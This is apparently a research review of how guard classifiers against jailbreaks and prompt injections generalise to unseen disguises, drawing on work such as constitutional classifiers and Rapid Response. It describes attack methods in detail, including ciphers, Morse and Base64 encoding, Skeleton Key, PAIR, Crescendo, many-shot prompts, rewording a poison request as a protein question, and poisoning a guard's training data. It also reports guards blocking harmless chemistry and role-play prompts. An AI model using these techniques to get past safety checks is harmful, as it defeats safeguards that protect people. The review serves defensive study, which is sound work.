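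The harmless examples seem to have helped against other jailbreaks too. On the prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against the model trained only on disguised harmful requests and 16.0% of the time against the one also trained on disguised harmless requests. Some of the improvement may have come from more safety data overall. Shen and colleagues' prompts also aren't a withheld family, because people often paste such prompts into the chatbots whose conversations Jiang and colleagues mined for tricks.

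Disguising harmless examples only works if harmful and harmless examples are balanced within each transformation, not just overall. A training set could be half harmful and still have mostly harmful ciphers and mostly harmless translations. The labels must also be right. *JavelinGuard* (2025) quotes a prompt from a public test set that asks how to translate a historical novel and tells the model to override its previous requests. The test set labels this a jailbreak, although the question is harmless. Many labels like that in a training set would directly teach suspicion of disguise. Even perfect balance only covers the transformations in *S*, so a guard that recognises harm under those and no others would fit the data perfectly.

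A guard can easily memorise three disguises, but if there are thousands, it may be easier to learn one rule about requests. Variety helps only if the disguises differ in ways that matter to the model. Jiang and colleagues sorted the tricks they found into 5,688 groups, but a guard may still treat thousands of tricks as one pattern, a long prompt with a role and some odd instructions. A large model may also memorise a long list of disguises easily.

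Training on varied disguises does not discourage a classifier from flagging anything that looks odd, because that rule covers a thousand disguises as easily as three. A developer who wants the classifier to learn a harm concept needs both varied disguises, to discourage it from memorising a list, and disguised harmless examples, to discourage it from treating disguise itself as a sign of harm.

### What edited pairs taught in other tasks

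Researchers tested a closely related idea, counterfactual augmentation, on other language tasks before it became common in guards. Someone makes a small edit to a training example that reverses its label, and the model trains on both versions. Since nearly everything else stays the same, the model should learn that the label depends on the edited part. The transformations in guard training instead change the form and keep the label. The closest equivalent to counterfactual augmentation for a guard is a pair of prompts with the same disguise but different requests, such as a retired chef explaining how to make a lemon cake and the same chef explaining how to make a nerve agent.

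Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked whether such pairs help with kinds of edit the model hasn't seen. They began with a simple mathematical model in which each example has a label *y* of 1 or −1, robust features that keep their connection with the label, and spurious features that may lose it outside the training data. Each feature's average is *y* times some constant. A perfect edit reverses all the robust features and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. When the original and edited examples are combined, the spurious features have the same average under both labels, and a linear model gives them zero weight.

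Trouble starts when the editors change only some of the robust features. The others then also have the same average under both labels, so the model throws them out with the spurious ones. Let *μ* be the vector of averages for all the robust features, scaled so that ‖*μ*‖² = 1, and let *μ*₁ be the part that belongs to the edited ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, Joshi and He prove that partial editing gives a larger error than no editing if

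‖*μ*₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

In this model, edits that cover half of the real signal do more harm than good.

Their experiments partly supported this. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set contained 700 original examples and 700 copies with the same kind of edit. A model trained with copies that had inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind, while a model trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 74.9%. On examples where the edit added or removed a negation, the first model scored only 55.0% and the second scored 69.3%.

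Results were more encouraging on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on examples in which single words had been replaced improved accuracy on all four of the other kinds of edit that Joshi and He tested, raising it from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantities. So training on one kind of edit doesn't always teach a narrow rule. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit but kept the total at 1,400 examples, the model also did better on a different dataset.

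Other results are mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary new ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser edits to film reviews, and these worked better than people's minimal edits in most tests on outside data. Joshi and He found that edited data helped BERT slightly but hurt the stronger RoBERTa. Because results can change with the model, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than today's, the exact numbers are probably a poor guide to how current guards would perform.

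The mathematical warning still applies, so both the training data and the test need harmless requests that differ from harmful ones in many ways. Suppose a developer makes every harmless twin by replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with the name of a food. The guard could then learn a list of chemicals and ignore the rest of the request, such as the quantities or the equipment. It would pass a crossed test built from the same kind of twins, because it would be responding to *q*, but an attacker who called the chemicals "food flavorings" could still get past it.

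### Cases that strain the definitions

A harmless message may be in a cipher that the guard can't read. Its true label is 0, but the guard can't apply a rule about *q* without recovering *q*, so it can only judge by how often such messages are harmful. If it flags the message, the crossed test will count this as suspicion of disguise, even if the guard has an excellent harm concept for everything it can read. A tester can separate failure to decode from suspicion of disguise by first asking the guard's base model to decode each message, then reporting the results for unreadable messages separately.

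In fiction, it is hard to say where the transformation ends and the request begins. If a user asks for a story in which a grandmother bakes a lemon cake and reads out every quantity and oven setting, anyone could bake from it, so the request is for a recipe and the story is a disguise. If the user only wants a warm scene in a kitchen that smells of lemon, the story is the request. With a poison in place of the cake, the first story is harmful and the second is usually harmless. The test is whether the answer would work outside the story, which can be applied directly to the text an output classifier receives, while an input classifier has to predict the result from the prompt.

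*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard missed several harmful requests inside long fictional narratives or role-play, apparently because the harmless text diluted the signs of harm. *SelfGuard* reports the opposite mistake, false alarms on role-play prompts.

A paraphrase can become so vague that the request changes, as when people attacking the system built by Sharma and colleagues reworded a question about a poison as one about protein. Many people have harmless reasons to extract protein. In the notation above, the new message expresses a different request, *q*′, whose label is 0, so it is no longer *T*(*q*). A guard that lets it through has applied the harm concept correctly, even if the answer helps the attacker a little. A tester who counts the message as harmful will underestimate the guard's recall, and a developer who trains on it as harmful will teach the guard to flag ordinary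 biochemistry.

No sharp line separates a paraphrase from a different request. A question can go from naming a toxin to "a toxic protein", then "a protein", then "useful substances", losing some detail at each step. Comparing the answers, as Sharma and colleagues do, gives a workable cut-off, but someone still has to decide how much of the original answer must remain.

### Blocking everything unreadable

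A guard that blocks every unreadable message fails the crossed test, but its developer may have wanted it to block them. Sharma and colleagues extend their rule against ciphers to any text that is "completely unintelligible", so that someone can investigate it. In effect, they replace the label *h*(*q*) with max(*h*(*q*), *u*(*x*)), where *u*(*x*) is 1 if the message is unreadable or tries to set up a code. A guard that flags a harmless message in an unknown cipher has learned this label correctly.

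Whether it is sensible to block every message that uses a particular disguise depends mostly on how many harmless people use it. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are unreadable and 60 of those hide harmful requests. Blocking all 100 stops 60 attacks and causes 40 false alarms. If 50,000 messages use role-play and 50 of those are harmful, blocking all role-play stops 50 attacks and causes 49,950 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but ciphers are surely much rarer than role-play in ordinary use, and blocking unreadable messages looks like a good policy for a guard against chemical weapons.

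The same behaviour is a mistake when a guard is used to judge whether jailbreaks worked. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested WildGuard, which reads both the request and the answer, in this role and found that it labelled 71% of garbled answers unsafe. A garbled answer is no use to an attacker, so these errors would make attacks look more successful than they were.

A policy of blocking unreadable text also has to define "unreadable" more narrowly than "unreadable to this guard". A small guard may not understand any Zulu, and blocking everything it can't read would shut out people writing in their own language. To serve Zulu speakers, the developer needs a guard that can read Zulu. The policy doesn't help against attacks that use fiction or paraphrase, because those are readable, and an attacker whose ciphers fail can switch to them.

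## What happened when whole transformations were withheld

Sharma and colleagues left some transformations out of the training data for their chemical-weapons guards, then used those transformations to attack the guards. They started with ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons and disguised them by combining building blocks they call jailbreak primitives. One primitive might wrap a question in a story and another might translate it. The primitives came from published jailbreaks, from attacks Anthropic had found while trying to break its own prototypes, and from text transformations such as ciphers, translations and rewordings by a language model.

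The researchers kept only the attacks that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so an attack that got past the guards could have led to a harmful answer.

Because some of the building blocks also appeared in the training data, the researchers set apart 5,681 attempts for a stricter test. These attempts used primitives and transformations that the training augmentation hadn't used, and they included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed specifically for attacking systems with classifiers.

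### Which attacks the headline figure covers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the protected model, blocked 14% of the attacks on its own. With an input classifier and an output classifier, both made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system blocked about 95%.

The headline figure almost certainly covers both familiar and withheld transformations, not only the 5,681, even though the paper calls these attacks "held-out". Anthropic's announcement reports that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts, and an appendix to the paper also uses 10,000 outputs from these attacks.

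Even so, the mixed figure puts an upper limit on the success rate of the withheld attacks. An attack success rate of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts means 440 successes. If the 10,000 include all 5,681 withheld attempts, as the paper's word "subset" suggests, then at most 440 of those attempts succeeded, a rate of 7.7%. The system would then have stopped at least 92% of the withheld attacks, whichever set the headline figure describes.

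This is a strong result, but it measures the whole system rather than the recall of a single guard classifier. If an input classifier stopped only half of the withheld attacks and the output classifier stopped 90% of the rest, the system would stop 95% overall, even though its input classifier handled unseen transformations poorly.

The guards added few false alarms in ordinary use. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. False alarms were more common in chemistry. Of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier set.

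None of these collections includes both harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise, so the results can't show whether a guard recognised the harm or only reacted to the disguise. A guard that caught a cipher withheld from training may instead have been applying the rule against teaching the model a code.

The choice of thresholds also favoured the guards somewhat. Within their limits on false alarms, the researchers picked the pair of thresholds with the highest recall on the jailbreak set itself. They therefore used the test attacks to decide how to divide the permitted false alarms between the two classifiers. This would have made little difference with a single classifier, because the limit on false alarms would have fixed its threshold. The benefit was probably small even with two, because two thresholds can't be fitted very closely to thousands of attacks.

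Developing the guards against the same test many times could have mattered more. Sharma and colleagues recommend building evaluation sets reliable enough for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise its score. If they did this with the withheld attacks, those attacks influenced the guards without entering the training data.

The researchers also compared their guards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a guard. They tried it with written instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples from the training set. The trained guards caught more attacks than all three versions, although they were based on a smaller model. Training clearly helped, but it taught the guards both Anthropic's definition of a chemical-weapons request and a range of disguises for such requests, and the comparison doesn't show which of these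 improved detection more.

### Bigger guards, more data and more transformations

In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. This measure doesn't count the protected model's own refusals.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained guards from five models in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of data and the same settings for each. Recall rose consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and withheld attacks also shrank. The larger guards probably started with more useful knowledge, such as a better grasp of rare languages and codes. They had no more guard training data than the smaller ones, so seeing more disguises can't explain the improvement.

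A smaller gap between detection rates for familiar and withheld attacks is good for the developer, but an attacker's relative gain from novelty can grow even as the gap shrinks. Suppose a small guard catches 80% of familiar attacks and 50% of withheld ones, while a large guard catches 98% and 90%. The gap falls from 30 points to 8, but a new disguise makes an attack 2.5 times as likely to get past the small guard (50% against 20%) and five times as likely to get past the large one (10% against 2%).

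Another experiment from Anthropic supports the idea that the starting model matters. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained guards on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They made some guards by retraining every layer of a small model, and others by retraining only the last layer or last few layers of a much larger one. They tested the guards on about 4,000 questions disguised with a mixture of familiar and withheld transformations, plus 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack other guards.

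Retraining one layer of the largest model worked slightly better than retraining all of a model about a quarter of its size. On fresh examples of the kind they had trained on, the partly retrained guards had considerably larger errors than fully retrained guards that did equally well on the test, so their performance fell less when the attacks changed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger starting model helped these guards generalise. Because the test mixed familiar transformations, withheld ones and human attacks, it can't show how much of the advantage came from the withheld ones.

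Sharma and colleagues also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on portions of their data and found substantially higher recall with the larger portions. They then varied the number of transformations, and recall generally rose as they added more. This last experiment bears most directly on whether augmentation helps a guard recognise attack styles that were not in its training data.

The researchers ran this experiment on only a quarter of the training data. If they held that amount fixed as they added transformations, each transformation had fewer examples, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training examples. But a guard with little data may gain more from variety than one with plenty, and the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would be as large with the full training set. The choice of transformations also matters, because ten more ciphers would count the same on the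 curve as ten unrelated disguises but could teach a guard very different things.

Akhi found no comparable benefit from a larger model or more training data in a much smaller guard for prompt injections. With three attack types withheld from training, the guard's accuracy was 76.2% when it trained on a quarter of the prompts, 72.0% on half and 75.5% on all of them. Three sizes of the underlying model, DeBERTa, scored 80.4%, 73.2% and 75.5%, from smallest to largest. The scores of the two smaller models varied by about 10 points between training runs, so the ranking is unreliable.

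Adding 24 examples from two of the withheld types raised accuracy on the remaining prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 120 examples instead of 24 did no better.

These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, since scale may help mainly when it brings new knowledge or variety. Akhi's prompts came from a small number of templates, so more data mostly meant more copies of the same patterns. All three DeBERTa models are also far smaller than any Claude model and may have learned too little about encoded text for their size differences to matter.

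### Why output classifiers did better on withheld attacks

In the scaling experiments, output classifiers had higher recall on the withheld set than on the familiar one. Recall is usually lower on withheld attacks. Sharma and colleagues call the finding counterintuitive and offer two explanations.

One is that the answers weren't new in kind. The researchers chose what to withhold by how each question was disguised, but an output classifier never receives the question, and a question in a new disguise can still get a familiar kind of answer. If someone asks for a lemon cake in Morse code and the model replies in English, "Cream the butter and sugar," the output classifier receives an ordinary recipe. So the output classifier wasn't really tested on withheld transformations, and its high recall is little evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar disguise.

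The other explanation is that the attacks damaged the answers. In early experiments, the withheld set contained more jailbreaks that made the protected model less capable. The researchers suspect that its clumsier answers looked more suspicious and were easier to catch. Elaborate disguises could plausibly make a model less capable, given how far Claude Opus 4's science scores fell under the two attacks that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes. But a less accurate answer doesn't necessarily look strange, and nobody has shown that the output classifiers were responding to strangeness. If they were, the advantage may not last, because a more capable model could answer the same disguised question fluently and give the classifier less to detect.

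An output classifier does not have to decipher a disguised prompt unless the answer is disguised too. This makes it a useful backup for an input classifier that fails on new transformations.

When attackers do ask for a disguised answer, a classifier can still decode Base64 from the answer alone, but it needs the question to understand some other disguises. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a riddle about "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer is a recipe for hydrochloric acid that uses the same poetic names, so a classifier that reads only the answer can't tell what they refer to.

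Anthropic's original design used the input classifier to catch such arrangements before the model replied. The input classifier therefore still needs to handle new disguises, even when the output classifier is good. If it misses an unfamiliar way of arranging a disguised answer, the output classifier has to detect an unfamiliar disguise too.

### What the average leaves out

The system coped with unfamiliar transformations in this test, but outsiders can't tell how different these were from the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues don't report separate results for each withheld family, and they haven't published the building blocks. A cipher missing from the training data could belong to a new family or be one more variant among many familiar ciphers.

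The average could also hide a serious weakness, because the 440 successful attacks could include every attack from one small family. That extreme case is unlikely, since no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. But a transformation could still have worked on eight or nine of them, which would make it very useful to an attacker.

Akhi's experiment is far smaller but reports families separately and includes harmless prompts in the same forms, which makes it a crossed test on withheld families. Akhi wrote 200 new prompts, 50 for each combination of form (split or encoded) and label (harmful or harmless). The split prompts divided an instruction between places such as the fields of a data file, and the encoded prompts used encodings such as binary. These are the results for the guard before it had trained on any split or encoded attacks, averaged over three training runs.

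| Withheld family | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split instructions | 96.0% | 23.3% | 72.7 points |
| Encoded instructions | 23.3% | 8.0% | 15.3 points |

The guard caught nearly all the harmful split prompts and let most of the harmless ones through, so it had learned something about malicious instructions that still applied after splitting. The split form itself also made it somewhat more likely to flag a prompt, since it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless split prompts, compared with about 6% of the harmless prompts in the main test. This comparison is rough because the prompts were different.

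The guard flagged few encoded prompts. It flagged harmful ones more often than harmless ones but still missed more than three-quarters of the attacks. Its average detection rate across the two families, about 60% of withheld attacks, does not reflect its performance on either one.

### The precedent from image recognition

Researchers found the same problem in image recognition years before guards for language models were common. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures with one kind of distortion and tested it on pictures with others.

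Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others, but sometimes made it worse than that of a network trained on ordinary colour pictures. The most striking failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

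This result made it risky to assume that two disguises are similar to a machine just because they look similar to people. The opposite mistake is to test on disguises that are too similar to the ones used in training. Mintun and colleagues (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, noted that a popular benchmark of damaged photographs came with a separate set of distortions for checking models during development. These looked much like the benchmark's own distortions, so the researchers didn't expect them to work well for their own checks. A developer who withholds one cipher and trains on five similar ones has the same problem.

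Researchers continued to use augmentation after these early findings. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach that consistently improves the robustness of image models, and cites work that combines several kinds. The older experiments show that training on a single distortion prepares a model poorly for different ones, but not that training on dozens would fail in the same way.

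### The same experiment with toxic comments

The closest equivalent for text is *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which disguised toxic and harmless online comments in nine ways. Seven changed words, for example by repeating letters, swapping them, or replacing them with similar-looking characters. The other two put random harmless words or a claim of authority, such as "I am a scientist", in front of the comment. The researchers kept only disguised comments that fooled an existing detector, so the test was harder than one using a random sample of disguised comments.

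They then trained a separate BERT detector on each disguise and tested it on all nine. Half of the comments were toxic, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. On the disguises they had trained on, the detectors averaged 85.0%. Averaging the other 72 combinations in their results gives 61.8%. The averages differ greatly depending on whether the training and test disguises work in the same way:

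| Training disguise | Tested on a different word change | Tested on a different added opening |
|---|---|---|
| Word change | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Added opening | 56.4% | 90.8% |

Training on changed words did not help detectors recognise added openings. The best of the 14 results was 51.3%. Transfer between the two kinds of opening, however, was almost complete. A detector trained on openings of random words scored 91.9% on claims of authority, compared with 92.7% for the detector trained on those claims.

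Kang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors trained on one disguise cannot generalise to others is too strong. Even among the word changes, a detector trained on missing letters scored 80.8% on swapped letters and 79.8% on partly masked words. But the detector trained on repeated letters scored 83.9% on repeated letters and no more than 50.8% on anything else. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on inserted symbols gave 74.1% on repeated letters, while training on repeated letters gave exactly 50% on inserted symbols.

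A detector that gives every comment the same verdict scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. It could be flagging nothing, as it would if it had learned a list of known disguises, or flagging everything, as it would if it had learned to treat any disguise as suspicious. The published accuracies can't distinguish the two. In one case the researchers describe, several detectors missed the insult "you are dumb" when symbols were inserted into it, which fits the list explanation.

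Kang and colleagues disguised harmless comments too, which evidently didn't ensure that detectors transferred to a new family of disguises. But each detector was trained on only one disguise, whereas a modern guard may be trained on dozens, and BERT is a weak starting model by current standards. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a single disguise in training, but much weaker evidence against using a wide range of them.

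### Two tests with nearly perfect transfer

Some detectors of prompt injections transfer almost perfectly to types they weren't trained on. *BASIS* (2026) describes probes that read the internal activity of the language model Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained each probe to separate clean prompts from one of six types of injection, such as an instruction to ignore earlier orders or a fake ending to the task. They then tested every probe on all six types.

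Every combination had an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean prompt, so the probes ranked all or nearly all attacks above all clean prompts. Their predictions were somewhat less confident on types they hadn't trained on. Training on all six types produced better-calibrated probabilities, but the ranking had almost no room to improve.

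The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* did almost as well on attacks that all tried to extract a system prompt. Its lowest recall on any withheld family was 99.90%.

Perfect transfer in these tests doesn't overturn the poor results for toxic comments, because the attacks here had much more in common with one another. All six types in *BASIS* planted an instruction where none belonged, and one type combined several of the others. A probe could rank them perfectly by detecting the planted instruction, whatever it asked for. The clean prompts contained no planted instructions, so the test doesn't show how the probes would treat a harmless instruction in the same place, such as a line in an email asking the reader to reply by Friday.

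## What happened when only a variant was withheld

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can often change it slightly instead of inventing a new one. The guard then faces a new variant of a family it has trained on, which should be easier to catch than a member of a withheld family. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the most detail. The researchers started with as few as one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and fine-tuned a guard on the results. They then attacked the guard with the same six strategies and with a changed version of each.

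| Strategy | How it works | Version in training | Changed version in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking language model rewords the request until it succeeds | Reworded request | Also translates some words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides an altered request in a harmless-looking task | Completing a Python script or a table | Completing a paragraph |
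| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Instruction to add a warning | Also tells the model to begin with a word of agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests | Some examples | More examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Plain text | User messages in Base64 or leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits |
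| Cipher | Encodes the request | Shifted alphabet, or a number for each character (ASCII codes) | Morse code |

Peng and colleagues proposed this procedure as an alternative to building a guard that withstands every attack from the start. A company would watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train its guard against each one.

### Training on imitations

The guard was Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It screened prompts for three protected models, including GPT-4o. The training attacks, the test of known strategies and the test of variants each used different forbidden requests, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorising them.

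To produce an imitation, the researchers gave the language model Llama 3.1 one real attack and a different forbidden request. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the new request. The researchers supplied the opening words of each reply so that the model wouldn't refuse. They generated about 5,000 or 6,000 attacks, depending on the protected model, and added an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat. After fine-tuning the guard, they adjusted its threshold to keep the system's refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

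With one real example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on known strategies and by 93.6% on variants, averaged over the three protected models. These are relative reductions, so if 40 of every 100 attacks had succeeded before, about 1 in 600 attacks using a known strategy would still succeed, as would about 1 in 40 variants. The guard stopped most variants, but assuming both kinds started with the same success rate, a variant was roughly 16 times as likely to get through as a known strategy.

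Other methods' performance fell further on the variants. One used regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that match sequences of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regex for each attack and revised it up to four times if it missed the attack or matched a harmless prompt. The system then blocked any prompt that matched any regex. After one example per strategy, the regexes cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold, but their performance fell much further on variants than the fine-tuned guard's did. That makes sense, because a regex written for strings of two- and three-digit numbers will catch ASCII codes but not the dots and dashes of Morse code.

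Another method trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. Its performance also dropped more on the variants than the fine-tuned guard's did, although it learned from the same attacks and the same source of harmless prompts. The fine-tuned guard had evidently learned something more general than which prompts resembled its training examples. That could have been a concept of harm or a general tendency to flag prompts that look disguised.

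### A thousand copies or a thousand imitations

To measure what the imitations contributed, Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on repeated copies of the one real example of each strategy, enough to match the size of a dataset built with 1,000 imitation attempts. Across known strategies and variants combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time after this training, compared with about 1.3% after training with the imitations. The datasets were the same size, so the amount of data alone can't explain this ninefold difference.

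However, the imitations varied both the request and the story that disguised it. Suppose the real attack is the retired pastry chef's grandson asking for a lemon cake. A guard trained on a thousand copies of this attack could learn to flag the word "lemon". The imitations replace the lemon cake with other dishes, but they also rewrite the chef and the grandson. A third version of the training set could have kept the story word for word and changed only the dish. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the guard needed varied disguises or only varied requests. If varied requests were enough, a developer could create the training examples by pasting new requests into the original attack.

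The combined figure also doesn't show whether the imitations helped mainly with variants. After training on all the imitations, the average was 1.3%, so if the two tests counted equally, variants succeeded at most 2.6% of the time. But the 12% could have come mostly from variants or mostly from known strategies.

The number of imitations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them. Replacing the weakest writer (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but results didn't improve steadily with ability across the models in between. Imitations helped the regexes and the embedding classifier less than they helped the fine-tuned guard, and attack success against them only about halved.

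Peng and colleagues varied the examples of each disguise, and Sharma and colleagues saw a similar benefit from adding more disguises, so both kinds of variety seem to help.

### How new the variants were

Several of the changed attacks reused tricks that were already in the training set. The PAIR variant translated words, misspelled sensitive ones and inserted random characters, all of which the training version of ReNeLLM could also do. A guard that had learned to spot misspelled words in a ReNeLLM attack could spot them in a PAIR attack too, so success on the PAIR variant is evidence about new combinations of known tricks rather than new variants. The Crescendo variant was also partly a new combination, since it added an encoding to a familiar kind of conversation, but the encodings it used, Base64 and leetspeak, were not among the training ciphers.

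The many-shot variant was hardly new, because it only added more examples. It probably also contained an obvious clue. The original Llama Guard 2 had blocked every ordinary many-shot attack, so Peng and colleagues got the attacks past it by adding a sentence to each user message in the prompt saying that the message was safe. A guard that learned to flag this sentence would catch the attack however many examples it contained.

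The Skeleton Key variant kept the original instruction and added another, so a guard could catch it by recognising the original. The ReNeLLM variant changed more, replacing the code and table formatting that surrounded the request in training with paragraphs. Morse code was the clearest case of a new variant, since a Morse message shares almost no characters with one in ASCII codes or a shifted alphabet.

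The guard had trained on all six strategies in some form, so the 93.6% reduction is not evidence of how it would handle a seventh. Nor is it evidence that the guard recognised harm, because all the harmless prompts in training and testing were ordinary WildChat messages, and a guard that flagged anything unlike them could have done just as well.

Peng and colleagues took the small rise in refusals as a sign that the guard had become better at telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts, not merely stricter. They acknowledged that some of the benefit probably came from fitting the guard to WildChat, which was most likely not in Llama Guard 2's earlier training data.

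### Why ciphers are hard to interpret

The average over six strategies could hide a weakness in one of them. If all six variants had started with the same success rate and the other five had stopped working altogether, Morse code attacks could have kept 38% of their original success rate and the average reduction would still have been 93.6%.

Without special training, guards are very poor at catching ciphers. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports that two popular guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each blocked none of 100 harmful prompts in Morse code and none in Base64. If Llama Guard 2 was similar, almost any success it had on Morse code after fine-tuning must have come from the training examples in other ciphers.

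Those examples were better suited to teaching the guard to recognise a cipher than to recognise a harmful request. Peng and colleagues show a failed imitation that was meant to encode, in ASCII, a question about how to hack into a secure network. It decodes to a question about how to ensure secure access to a network with a device that needs no password. A failed imitation of the Skeleton Key attack replaced a request for a bomb with one for a device that warns a community of an emergency. The researchers report many unfaithful imitations. The training set contained about as many attacks as there were attempts to generate them, so most of these failures probably stayed in, labelled harmful. That would have made the guard more likely to flag a prompt because it was disguised.

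Akhi's small guard learned to catch new encodings from a few examples, but then also flagged most harmless encoded prompts. Peng and colleagues' guard may have done the same, which an attack success rate would not show.

A later experiment used a different kind of detector and found strong transfer between ciphers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) deals with attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher, then use the cipher to ask it harmful questions. The researchers trained a probe on the internal activity of several copies of Llama 3.1, some fine-tuned on ordinary tasks and others on one of four ciphers.

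| Cipher | How it hides a message | In the probe's training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut50 and Walnut51 | Replaces each letter using a scrambled alphabet | Yes | 100% |
| Walnut52 | Uses a differently scrambled alphabet | No | 96.8% |
| StartSpeak | Puts each word at the start of a line of poetry | Yes | 100% |
| EndSpeak | Puts each word at the end of a line of poetry | No | 99.3% |
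| Keyed Polybius | Replaces letters using a scrambled grid | No | 99.5% |

The paper counts Keyed Polybius as an unseen family but also describes it as a simple substitution cipher, like the ASCII codes in the probe's training data. By this report's definitions, it is another variant. The probe did poorly on new ciphers when trained only on plain text. Adding one kind of cipher to the training data improved its performance substantially, and adding others brought smaller improvements.

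The poetry ciphers are informative because their messages don't look encoded. A Claude model instructed to reject encrypted messages caught everything in the scrambled alphabets but only 45.8% of harmful prompts in StartSpeak and 80.7% in EndSpeak. The probe therefore relied on something less obvious than strange characters. It also had an advantage over an ordinary input classifier, because the model it monitored had already learned to read the cipher.

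But the researchers gave only harmful prompts to the models that had learned ciphers. A probe could have scored well by detecting that a message was encoded, or even that the model had been trained on a cipher, without detecting harm. To rule this out, they would have needed to test those models on harmless encoded prompts too, such as a recipe for lemon cake in EndSpeak for the model that had learned EndSpeak.

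### Newer guards and quicker updates

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, studied how quickly guards learn a new attack from real examples instead of imitations. They updated each guard on one example at a time, using up to about 50 examples of each of ten attacks, and tested it on 50 others. Their own guard, built on the small language model GPT-2, reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard 3.

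Guards learned attacks built from fixed templates fastest and took longer to learn Base64 and translation into Zulu. In another test, one guard learned all ten kinds of attack in turn, moving on once it caught 95% of the current kind. It caught 86% of the Base64 attacks, 92% of the Zulu ones and all of the other eight kinds. When trained on every available example, it caught all the attacks.

For these results, Yang and colleagues tested each guard on new requests that used the attack it had just learned, not on changed versions of that attack. Such fast learning suggests that the guards were recognising the form of the attacks. GPT-2 is very unlikely to have learned to decode a shifted alphabet from a few dozen examples, yet the guard built on it caught every attack that used one.

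The check on ordinary prompts was also weak. About two-thirds of them were harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of about 80% for detecting harmful prompts. The larger version of Llama Guard had a median score of 80% after its updates, so judging by the score alone, it could have been flagging nearly everything. The GPT-2 guard did somewhat better, at 85%.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) reran the procedure from *Rapid Response* with newer models. They used Llama Guard 4 as the guard and versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 to write the imitations. They trained on 300 real examples each of PAIR, Crescendo and cipher attacks. The guard flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of prompts in four collections of harmless requests. They were mainly concerned that attackers could corrupt the training data by hiding instructions to the model writing the imitations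 inside a jailbreak.

Their comparison with an uncorrupted guard includes a small test of new variants. When the researchers worked Harry Potter themes into PAIR attacks, the uncorrupted guard missed none of them. When they only inserted the characters' names, it missed 5.3%. The guard had still trained on the underlying strategy, with far more real examples than the single one in Peng and colleagues' hardest test. All three strategies were also public before Llama Guard 4 came out, so the guard may have trained on similar attacks even earlier.

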